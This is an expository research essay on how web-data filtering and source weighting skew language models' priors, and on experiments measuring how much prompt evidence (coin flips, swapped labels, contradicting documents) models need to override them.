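Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on pages from the websites they studied. One set of rules came from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021. The table shows how often those rules removed English pages from different kinds of site.

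| Site's topic, author or region | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| Women's fashion | 47% |
| Law | 19% |
| Jewellery designers | 42% |
| Counsellors | 16% |
| Eastern Asia | 31% |
| Northern Europe | 26% |

The rules kept 69% of pages from Eastern Asia and 74% from Northern Europe, which changes the ratio between them by about 7%, a small effect compared with the 65-fold difference between Czech and Arabic. The rules affected subject matter more, keeping 53% of the fashion pages and 81% of the legal ones. The researchers read some fashion and shopping pages that had scored badly on tests for English and found mainly product names and specifications. The original pages may have relied on pictures. These tests can also discard English text from countries where pages mix languages.

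Filtering has a much larger effect on some groups. Deas and colleagues searched 12 corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many Black Americans speak. Its share of documents ranged from 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which has little filtering, to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational material. C4, a corpus Google built in 2019, exists with and without a filter for banned words. By the researchers' counts, that filter removed about 37% of the documents in African American Language and about 8% of documents overall.

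These counts come from an automatic classifier that made many mistakes. When three native speakers checked documents from C4, they found features of the variety in only 23% to 45% of them, depending on how confident the classifier was. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true shares may be even lower, unless the classifier also missed many genuine examples. Some of the text that did qualify came from song lyrics or companies' social media accounts, so a model trained on it would learn an odd version of how people talk.

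Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested the C4 block list on sentences that mention people's gender. It flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Both rates are high because the test included only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, so neither applies to ordinary text. The direction of the gap also depends on the filter, since a list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged the transgender mentions slightly less often than the cisgender ones. Two annotators who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, though the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

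Classifiers trained to recognise "quality" can favour the writing of some social groups over others. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) applied this kind of filter to American high school newspapers and compared the results with census data on the schools' areas. According to the introductory guide *Language Models* (2023), the filter favoured writing typical of wealthier or more educated groups, and its scores did not reflect whether a text was true or had won a Pulitzer Prize.

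Quality filtering doesn't reliably remove harmful material either. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested a classifier that was trained with pages linked by Reddit users as its examples of good text. The classifier removed 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those that other filters had classed as harmful, so the harmful share of the remaining text would have gone up.

### How developers weight their sources

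A developer can train on some sources more than once and use only part of others. If a source makes up 1% of the collected text and the developer uses it five times while using everything else once, its share of the training text rises to 4.8%. These choices can correct a skew in the collected text or make it worse.

*Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) notes that the companies behind models such as ChatGPT and Claude do not disclose the precise composition of their training data. *Alignment Debt* (2025) reports that developers of proprietary models stopped publishing such breakdowns. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the prior weight, *w*, of a language or a newspaper in any of the leading models. Figures from open corpora are the nearest substitute, but they may not match a company's training data, because the company may have bought books, added text in neglected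 languages or generated new documents.

Public datasets give some idea of how text changes between a crawl and a finished collection. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares how languages are represented among the world's speakers, in Common Crawl pages, and in the volume of datasets on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share data and models.

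| Language | Speakers | Common Crawl pages | Hugging Face data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% | 42.1% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 14.3% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Spanish | 6.8% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Arabic | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Japanese | 1.5% | 5.6% | 3.1% |

The world has about 1.3 English speakers for every Chinese speaker, but the crawl has 7.5 English pages for every Chinese page, and the platform has 57 times as much English data as Chinese. The last column counts only single-language datasets. Multilingual datasets make up another 35% of the volume, and many datasets on the platform are for purposes other than training language models. The column shows what data is easy to obtain rather than what any developer uses.

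### Frequencies stated in the text

Training text also contains censuses, mortality tables and corrections of popular mistakes, from which a model can learn true rates. This is a serious objection to inferring false beliefs directly from skewed coverage.

The rate a text states for something, such as heart disease's 29% share of American deaths, can differ from how often the text mentions it. Training fits a model to both frequencies, but in different contexts. The likely continuations of "The share of Americans who die of heart disease is" come from statistical writing, while those of "Her uncle died of" come from novels, news and obituaries. Log loss scores each token in its own context and doesn't penalize inconsistency between contexts, so a model can fit the text perfectly in both places and still make two predictions that disagree.

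The objection therefore works for direct questions about well-documented rates. Experiments are needed to show whether a stated rate also improves the model's other predictions. Some evidence suggests that knowledge can spread beyond the contexts where it appeared. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier work had found that small models exaggerated the bias of their training text, but this study's results suggested that very large models, such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, could overcome some of it.

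Other experiments show that a model can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to reproduce it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they asked it to lay out the distribution in a single response, it gave 70% and 30%. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. Over five such tasks, the error averaged 0.52 for separate answers and 0.03 for descriptions.

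In those tasks, the prompt supplied the right proportions. Jang and colleagues also used 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, where the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. When GPT-4o played 100 different respondents one at a time, the error in the combined answers was 0.46. Asking it once for the distribution of opinion cut the error to 0.22. Choosing simulated respondents who matched the real sample did not help, so the error did not come from simulating the wrong people.

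Newer models had the same problem. Jang and colleagues gave five tasks to each of five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The error was never above 0.05 for descriptions, but it was above 0.20 for separate answers in 21 of the 25 cases.

Post-training caused much of this failure. In three families of small models, the base models had average errors of about 0.2, and the post-trained versions had average errors of 0.34 to 0.54. In OLMo-2, the error grew at every stage of post-training. A model that gives the same answer every time also isn't reproducing how often the training text mentions each answer. The experiments support only the conclusion that a model can have the right figure and still produce other output that doesn't match it.

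The gap extends to predictions about behaviour. *Bias Cascade* (2026) asked models about known effects from research on human behaviour and had them simulate the people involved. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 when judging the effects and 0.453 when simulating them, and every other model tested also did worse at simulation. Depending on the model, between 21% and 35% of the simulated effects went in the wrong direction. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar gap in simulations of public opinion. It recommends asking the model to state the distribution, then using a separate program to draw individual answers.

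That remedy works only if the model has learned the distribution. A statistic has to pass through the same four steps as any other text. For example, an agency has to collect and publish it, and a crawler has to find it. According to Badhe and colleagues, a small fraction of facts appear very often in web text, while most appear rarely. American mortality figures appear on thousands of pages, but many countries do not register most of their deaths, so there may be no reliable figure for the model to learn.

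## How much evidence a prompt needs to outweigh the prior

When training text gives a model a skewed prior, a user can put better evidence in the prompt. The argument's third premise is that a short prompt often contains too little evidence to outweigh the prior. Bayes' rule gives the amount an ideal reasoner would need, and we can judge real models against that standard.

### The arithmetic of odds

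In the umbrella example, one clue multiplied the odds of rain by nine. A second clue multiplies them again, provided the clues are independent of each other on rainy mornings and also on dry ones:

posterior odds = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio × …

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Equally strong clues each add the same amount to the log odds, so the number of clues a reasoner needs grows with the logarithm of the odds against the hypothesis.

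Suppose a source supplies 2% of the training text, so the odds are 49 to 1 against a given page coming from it. Suppose also that each observation on the page is twice as probable under this source as under the others. Five observations multiply the odds in the source's favor by 32, which isn't enough to overcome 49 to 1. A sixth raises the factor to 64, making the source more likely than not. If the odds were a million to 1 against, it would take twenty observations, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The table shows how many observations are needed.

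| Prior odds against | Likelihood ratio 1.1 | Likelihood ratio 2 | Likelihood ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 to 1 | 41 | 6 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 145 | 20 | 7 |

The odds in the second row are about 20,000 times longer, but overcoming them takes only three to four times as many observations. The quality of the evidence matters more, since a reasoner needs about seven times as many observations when each has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 as when each has a ratio of 2.

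A prompt often contains less evidence than its length suggests. Ten sentences copied from one press release count as roughly one observation, because anyone who had read the first could have predicted the other nine.

### Estimating a rate

Evidence accumulates differently when the unknown is a rate, such as how often a coin lands heads. Statisticians often describe a prior about a rate with a Beta distribution. A Beta(7,3) prior gives the same predictions as ten imaginary earlier flips, seven of them heads. After *n* real flips with *h* heads, the estimated chance of heads is

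(7 + *h*) / (10 + *n*)

Suppose the coin actually lands heads 20% of the time, and the flips roughly match that rate. The last column shows a prior with the same average but ten times the strength.

| Flips seen | Estimate from Beta(7,3) | Estimate from Beta(70,30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 45% | 65% |
| 100 | 25% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 25% |

In the coin-flip example, the evidence needed to reach a given estimate grows in proportion to the strength of the prior, so a prior ten times as strong takes ten times as many flips. If training has given a model a strong prior about a rate, a few examples should hardly change its estimate even if it updates perfectly, which is a problem only if the prior is wrong.

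### What a rare source costs

A classical result limits how much an ideal mixture predictor can lose by starting with a low weight on the right source. The probability it gives a passage is a sum over sources, and one term in that sum is the right source's weight, *w*, times the probability of the passage under that source. The total can't be smaller than this one term. Taking minus logarithms gives

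log loss of the mixture ≤ log loss of the right source + log(1/*w*)

The mixture's total extra loss, compared with a predictor that used only the correct source's probabilities from the start, is therefore at most log(1/*w*), however long the passage is. The limit is 5.6 bits for a source that makes up 2% of the text and 20 bits for one that makes up a millionth.

A loss of 20 bits averages a negligible 0.002 bits per token over a 10,000-token document. Over ten short answers, it could be 2 bits each, enough to cut the probability of each right answer to a quarter of what it should be. Most of the loss comes early, while the predictor is still working out which source produced the text, and a short prompt may end before the predictor has done so.

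*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* notes that a Bayesian predictor adapts to tasks from its task distribution faster, on average, than any other predictor. Common tasks count most in that average, so the predictor that is best on average can still adapt slowly to a rare task.

If *w* is zero, log(1/*w*) is infinite and the bound no longer limits anything. In the odds form, zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence can bring a reasoner back to a hypothesis they have completely ruled out. Models trained on Xie and colleagues' artificial language similarly failed on prompts from a concept missing from their training text. Current language models give every token a nonzero probability, so they never completely rule out a word, but they may still lack the pattern that would make the right word likely.

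### What models do with coin flips

Coin flips are a convenient test because the ideal answer is easy to calculate. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used them in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* to test small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2. They first measured each model's prior by comparing the probabilities it gave to "heads" and "tails" after 50 wordings of an unfinished sentence, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads, some strongly, though this may accurately predict how such sentences continue in written text.

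The researchers then stated the coin's bias in the prompt, as the percentage of flips that come up heads. The base models generally gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Post-trained models did somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%, but they were still biased towards heads.

Listing actual flips worked better than stating the percentage. As few as three flips moved the predictions significantly closer to the coin's true rate, and more flips helped further, though a gap remained even after 100. An ideal reasoner who trusted the stated percentage would learn far more from it than from three flips, which are weak evidence of the true rate. A list of results may help a base model because it is a pattern to continue. Larger models had no clear advantage. In the Pythia family, with models from 70 million to 12 billion weights, the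 largest was mostly worse than the smaller ones at using the flips.

To examine how the models update, Gupta and colleagues showed them 100 flips of a coin whose probability of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which counts all flips equally, did not match the models' predictions well. A version that gradually discounts older flips matched much better. It multiplies the existing counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip, so a γ of 1 means no discounting. The table gives the best-fitting γ for the three models tested both before and after post-training.

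| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |

A flip ten places back has 28% of the weight of the latest one when γ is 0.88, and less than 0.1% when γ is 0.47. The researchers say that post-trained models generally discount earlier flips more heavily, but Mistral did the opposite, and three pairs are too few to establish a rule.

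Some discounting of earlier flips was reasonable because the coin did change. But a γ of 0.31 gives the latest flip 69% of the total weight, which is far too much for a coin that changes once in 100 flips.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' errors come mainly from bad priors and that their updating is broadly sound. The discounting of earlier flips makes this less certain. If base Llama also applied its γ of 0.88 to a coin with a fixed 20% chance of heads, its estimate would typically be off by about 10 percentage points however many flips it saw, even once its prior no longer affected the estimate. Some of the gap after 100 flips could therefore come from discounting rather than from the prior.

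### Examples with swapped labels

Flipped-label experiments use the prompt to contradict a prior. The researcher shows a model film reviews with the labels swapped, so that praise counts as "negative", and then asks it to label a new review. A model that learns from the examples should swap its labels too.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) compared prompts with normal and swapped labels, using 16 examples per label on several tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave the true label 90.3% of the time with normal examples and 22.5% with swapped ones, so it mostly followed the examples. Small models hardly changed their answers. With swapped examples, the original GPT-3 models, including the largest, still gave the true label at least as often as guessing would, so the examples weakened their prior without reversing it. Larger models presumably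 have stronger priors about what "negative" means, so the fact that their answers change more suggests that each example gives them more evidence.

Post-training made the prior harder to override. When every label in the prompt was swapped, Google's PaLM fell to as low as 31% accuracy against the original labels, while versions further trained to follow instructions never fell below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored their ability to follow swapped labels, even though the fine-tuning included no such examples.

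*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that, in models with up to 70 billion weights, accuracy on swapped labels rose well above chance but levelled off below accuracy on normal labels, even when examples filled the whole prompt. A strong prior alone can't explain this plateau, because an ideal reasoner would keep improving as examples accumulated. However, the prompts were short by current standards, and more examples might have raised accuracy further.

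Following the examples in a prompt can be a disadvantage. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) confirms that larger models are more easily influenced by swapped labels, and treats this as sensitivity to noise. A model that follows deliberately swapped labels is also likely to follow accidentally wrong ones.

More recent results conflict. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on prompts with up to eight swapped examples and concluded that the models cannot learn the swap. The paper's main measure can't support this for tasks with two labels, because it counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do. The other figures suggest that the models had partly learned the swap. Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 90.4% of one set of film-review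 sentences correctly. After eight swapped examples, it followed the swap 52.6% of the time. Its accuracy on film reviews fell by 5 to 10 points after one example and by more than 40 after eight, so its answers were still changing at the largest number of examples tested.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested learned swapped labels on tasks that depend on understanding the text in the prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" and found that models performed very poorly with only examples in the prompt. Combining fine-tuning with examples in the prompt worked much better.

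The odds arithmetic may explain part of the disagreement. If a hypothesis starts at a million to 1 against and each example has a likelihood ratio of 2, its probability is only 0.1% after 10 examples. It rises to 12% after 17, just over 50% after 20, and 89% after 23. A researcher who stopped at 10 would conclude that the examples had no effect, although they had supplied half the evidence needed to reach 50%.

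Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found S-shaped curves of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts included up to 128 examples of answers the model would seldom give unprompted, and they ran a flipped-label test on sentences from financial news. Their formula, which adds the logarithm of the prior odds to a term for the evidence in the prompt, closely predicted the model's behaviour.

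In the formula that fitted best, evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, which can considerably increase the number needed to outweigh the prior. Suppose, for illustration, that *N* examples supply √*N* bits of evidence, where an ideal reasoner would get *N* bits. Overcoming prior odds of 49 to 1 then takes 32 examples instead of 6, and overcoming odds of a million to 1 takes about 400 instead of 20.

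### Whether models update by Bayes' rule

A system that follows Bayes' rule cannot learn anything, on average, from data it generates itself. Suppose a model has seen several flips of a coin and gives heads a 60% chance on the next one. It then generates twenty more flips and predicts again. Some sets of generated flips will raise the prediction and others will lower it, but the average over many repetitions must stay at 60%. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It applies when the order of the observations doesn't matter, as with repeated flips of the same coin.

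*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses the example of a drug trial to explain why drift in a model's predictions matters. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the predictions drift as the model generates the missing results, the drug will seem to become more or less effective even though no one has treated another patient.

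The tests covered Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several OpenAI models up to GPT-4. When the models saw 50 coin flips and generated 25 more, most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures became more common when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a version written in words about patients with a symptom and a disease.

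Long runs are a harsh test because even a small chance of error at each step adds up. A model with a 1% chance of error per step has a 22% chance of making at least one error within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on shorter runs, but the bell-curve failures occurred in those too. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

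A related objection is that shuffling the examples in a prompt often changes a model's prediction, whereas Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order a coin's flips appear in. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian updating. To estimate how much accuracy is lost, they compared the log loss of two Qwen2.5 models, for predictions made after 256 observations, with that of a Bayesian predictor that has a very weak prior.

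| Model | Two possible outcomes | Four possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.020 bits | 0.039 bits |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.011 bits | 0.022 bits |

Predicting a fair coin has an unavoidable loss of 1 bit per flip, so these extra losses are small. Order effects can survive training because log loss doesn't penalise inconsistency between contexts, such as two orders of the same examples. When Chlon and colleagues trained small models without position information, the order effects disappeared.

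The small gaps don't show that models give a strong prior the right weight. Almost any prior has little effect after 256 observations, and the models were compared with a predictor that had hardly any prior. With only four observations and four possible outcomes, the gap was larger, at 0.12 to 0.13 bits, even after the researchers averaged the models' predictions over different orders.

Order can also matter more in practical tasks. In one test, the models answered factual questions using 3 to 60 passages of evidence. Averaging predictions over several orderings of the passages reduced the loss by about 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5 7B, but only by about 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B.

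### Current models and explicit evidence

In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested much more capable models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each prompt listed 50 to 300 past cases with their outcomes and up to five yes-or-no features. In separate prompts, they asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case and for decisions under stated costs.

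With zero or one feature, none of the three models made an error that affected a decision, as long as it reasoned before answering. Errors, mainly in the probabilities, appeared with three features and grew with five. GPT-5.5 without reasoning made poor decisions even with no features. When the researchers gave it the probabilities, it chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time.

Some of the errors in the probabilities seem to come from a prior about how features affect the outcome. In the test, the outcome depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt didn't mention this. The errors were smaller when Sun and colleagues measured them against the frequencies for each exact combination of features. With five features, 20 of the 32 possible combinations appeared only about five times each, so the data fit many different assumptions.

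This is good evidence that current models can read a table of cases correctly, which the small models in the coin experiments might not have managed. But the cases were artificial, and the models had little prior knowledge to overcome. The test therefore doesn't show how the same models would weigh 50 cases against something repeated thousands of times in their training text.

### Training on an ideal reasoner's answers

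If models update imperfectly, developers can try to train them to update better. Qiu and colleagues did this in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), using a task in which an assistant recommends flights. In each of five rounds, the assistant chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It then learns which flight the user preferred, and can infer from this what the user cares about.

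Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on the flights that users preferred and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Those recommendations are sometimes wrong because the reasoner has seen only a few choices. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, compared the resulting versions of Gemma 2 9B. The copy trained on the reasoner's recommendations agreed with the reasoner 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on users' preferred flights. The original model's agreement was close to the one third expected by chance.

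The comparison somewhat favours the first copy, because the test measured agreement with the answers it had trained on. But its mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the ideal reasoner, it gave an average probability of 52% to the reasoner's second choice and 17% to the reasoner's last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the other copy. A likely reason is that the true answer in an early round often depends on preferences the user hasn't revealed yet. Training on true answers therefore rewards lucky guesses, whereas the ideal reasoner's answers reflect only what the evidence supports.

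Tsvilodub and colleagues could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both copies, and the first copy's estimates were closer to the ideal. Transferring these estimates into the second copy improved its recommendations, but not to the level of the first copy's. The second copy therefore had worse estimates and also used them less well. Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either copy, so order effects can be small after training of this kind.

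It is less clear how far such training carries over to other tasks. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve models' probabilities, their decisions, or both. Better probabilities did not always lead to better decisions, and training on decisions improved the decisions but not the probabilities. Training on both improved both, but only when the test used the same format as the training.

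### Evidence from earlier in a long prompt

In most text, the next word depends mainly on the words just before it. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Short-Context Dominance*, using three models of 7 or 8 billion weights. They took passages of up to 7,000 tokens from sources such as news articles, government reports and books. They showed a model the last 32 tokens of a passage, then added more of the preceding text until it confidently predicted the token that came next. In 75% to 80% of cases, the last 96 tokens, or roughly 70 English words, were enough.

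That figure covers only tokens the model predicted correctly and confidently with the full text, and some of the excluded tokens may depend on distant information. The researchers also ran a stricter test that required the shorter text to produce nearly the same probabilities for all possible next tokens. Short stretches passed this test less often, and many predictions needed almost the whole passage.

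Even so, the finding suggests why a model might neglect evidence from earlier in a prompt. Every token counts equally in the training loss, and attending to the last few lines helps predict most of them. A fact from page one that matters on page ten helps predict only a small share. A model can therefore achieve a low average loss while giving such facts too little weight.

To test whether language models give distant evidence too little influence, Vakilian and colleagues increased its influence. Their method compares the model's predictions from the full text with its predictions from only the last 32 tokens. Where the two differ enough, it boosts the tokens that the full text makes more probable. On questions about long stories, this raised Mistral 7B's score for overlap with the correct answers from 25.7 to 35.3 out of 100, and Qwen2 7B's from 33.6 to 38.5. The method added no information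 and left the weights unchanged, so the models had already picked up some of the distant evidence but were giving it too little influence on their answers.

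## When a document contradicts what the model has learned

Coin flips and swapped labels give a model evidence one piece at a time. More often, people give it a document that states an answer, such as a web page or a medical reference, and the model may have learned a different answer in training. Researchers call the facts a model can produce from its weights alone its parametric knowledge. A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between these facts and a document.

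In the standard experiment, researchers ask a question without any document and record the model's answer. They then ask it again with a passage that supports a different answer, and count how often the model keeps its own answer, switches to the passage's answer or gives a third one. Many studies report the memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = answers kept / (answers kept + answers switched)

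This ratio excludes answers that match neither the passage nor what the model learned, so a ratio of 30% does not mean that the model followed the passage in 70% of all cases.

### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. One altered passage has the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany". Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, instead had ChatGPT write new passages in support of false answers. One of these makes Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites a royal palace and an official website. (This Xie is not the one who explained in-context learning as Bayesian inference.)

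The two studies seem to contradict each other. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarises them as finding that models kept the learned answer about 47% of the time in the first and followed the passage about 96% of the time in the second. Results varied widely within both studies. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, the memorisation ratio ranged from 1.5%, on questions whose answers had not appeared in the model's fine-tuning, to at least 50% for the largest models on familiar questions. The 96% matches ChatGPT's result on one set of questions. By the same measure, the eight models tested on that set followed the false passages between 84% and 98% of the time.

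The quality of the passages explains part of the gap. Xie, Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on the same models. The models tended to keep their answers when a name had been swapped and to change them when the passage was fluent. A passage with a swapped name still contains details that fit the original name. For example, a passage that calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument is poor evidence for London.

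Training teaches a model how far to trust documents as well as what to expect about their subjects. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an older Google model, to answer questions from passages found by a search system. When the search was poor and the passages often lacked the answer, the models learned to rely more on memory. When the researchers added passages with swapped names to the fine-tuning, the memorisation ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that some memorisation, 2% to 15%, remained even when the researchers had altered every passage to contradict what the model had learned.

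### How far a document deserves trust

Neither keeping an answer nor giving it up is a mistake in itself. Suppose a reasoner gives its learned answer a probability of *p*, and documents of this kind are right in a share *r* of cases. If errors are spread evenly over the other possible answers, Bayes' rule gives the odds of the document's answer against the learned one:

(1 − *p*)/*p* × *r*/(1 − *r*)

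The table shows the resulting probability that the document is right, assuming that one of the two answers is.

| Confidence in the learned answer | Half of documents right | 90% right | 99.9% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 86% | over 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% | 91% |

A model that gives the document's answer in nearly every case, however high a probability it had assigned to a different answer beforehand, behaves as if documents were almost never wrong. That assumption is reasonable for a carefully checked reference library but not for the open web.

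### Obscure facts and famous ones

Jeripity Venkata tested how confidence affects a model's response to a false document. The study used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, divided into three equal groups by how well known their subjects were. Wikipedia pages on the most obscure subjects had 27 to 373 views a month, and those on the most famous had 2,893 to 492,490. Each "document" was one confident sentence that gave a false answer of the right kind, such as the wrong director for a film.

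In one condition, the prompt contained only this sentence and the question. In another, the model first answered the question itself, and the user then replied that a new source disagreed. In a smaller test of 100 questions, the model was instructed to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Document alone | After own answer, obscure subjects | After own answer, famous subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
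|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When the sentence stood alone, four of the five models accepted it almost every time, even on famous subjects. Once they had given their own answer, the overall acceptance rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5, and models became less likely to accept the false answer when the subject was more famous. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a subject's page views cut the odds of acceptance by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. The effect was weak for Gemini and disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

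These results count against the simplest form of the argument's third premise, that short contexts leave much of the prior in place. A single sentence was usually enough to change an answer about a single fact. But a model can give a document's answer without updating on it. A student in a reading test answers from the passage even if she thinks it is wrong, and a model given only a passage and a question may treat the task the same way. The effect of instructions supports this interpretation. When told to use only the document, every model gave the false answer nearly every time, but when told to use its own knowledge, Claude gave the false answer 7.6% of the time. *Task Matters* (2025) also examines how the effect of a conflict depends on the knowledge a task requires.

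The popularity gradient also appeared when the models were told to use their own knowledge. Llama gave the false answer for 55.9% of obscure subjects and 27.3% of famous ones. For Claude the figures were 11.8% and 0%. An instruction can therefore change which source a model uses, but how well the model has learned the subject still affects how reliably the instruction works.

Several features of the design limit these findings:

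- The message after the model's own answer included a warning that a new source disagreed, so some of the drop may come from the warning. Merely reminding GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, within a single message, had almost no effect.
- The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so many of the answers they gave up were also wrong.
- DeepSeek gave neither answer about a quarter of the time after committing itself, which makes its resistance look stronger than it was.
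- Some of the false answers were absurd. One made an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE the father of the American politician Rand Paul, and another named a man who died in 1954 as the director of *Breaking Bad*.

A model can detect absurdity more easily in a subject it has learned well, which could account for part of the popularity gradient. Jeripity Venkata checked this for Llama by removing all 60 questions on which it had resisted the document alone. The gradient shrank by about half but remained statistically significant.

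Popularity may also matter less for facts that change. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports experiments with facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Passages changed the models' answers least for facts that change over time, and changeability predicted this resistance better than popularity did. Unfortunately, these are the facts for which a model most needs a document. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring changeability by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, but that number can be high even when the fact itself never changes, such as who directed an old film.

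### Persuasion and susceptibility

Counting how often a model switches its answer misses smaller changes, such as when a passage lowers the model's confidence from 99% to 60%. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) therefore measured changes in the whole distribution of answers. Their paper was also among the early ones to find that context sways a model less when the question is about a familiar name.

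The persuasion score of a context *c*, for a question *q*, measures how far the context moves the model's probabilities for the possible answers *a*:

persuasion(*c*) = sum over *a* of P(*a* | *c*, *q*) × log [P(*a* | *c*, *q*) / P(*a* | *q*)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, here between the model's answers with and without the context. It is zero if the context changes nothing. The susceptibility score of a question about a particular name is the average persuasion score over many contexts, weighted by how probable each context is:

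susceptibility = sum over *c* of P(*c*) × persuasion(*c*)

Du and colleagues illustrate the idea by asking how friendly two people are after one has hugged the other. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a model knows nothing about Susie and Alia and gives "friends" a probability of 50%. A hug raises this to 90%, a quarrel lowers it to 10%, and the two contexts are equally common. Each context has a persuasion score of 0.53 bits, so the susceptibility is also 0.53 bits. For Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort, the model might start at 3%, rise to 5% after a hug and fall to 1% after a quarrel. The susceptibility is then about 0.01 bits.

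The researchers tested six Pythia models, whose training text is public, on 122 kinds of question, using equal numbers of real and invented names. In the model with 6.9 billion weights, answers about real names were significantly less susceptible than answers about invented ones for 73 kinds of open question and 61 kinds of yes-or-no question. The difference generally grew with model size and was not significant in the smallest model.

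Because the training text was public, the researchers could also count how often each name appeared within 50 words of its correct answer, a more direct measure of exposure than Wikipedia page views. Susceptibility fell as the count rose, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23. The pattern was clearest among the highest scores, since common pairs of names and answers were seldom highly susceptible, while rare pairs ranged from low to high. Frequent exposure therefore seems to limit how far a context can move a model.

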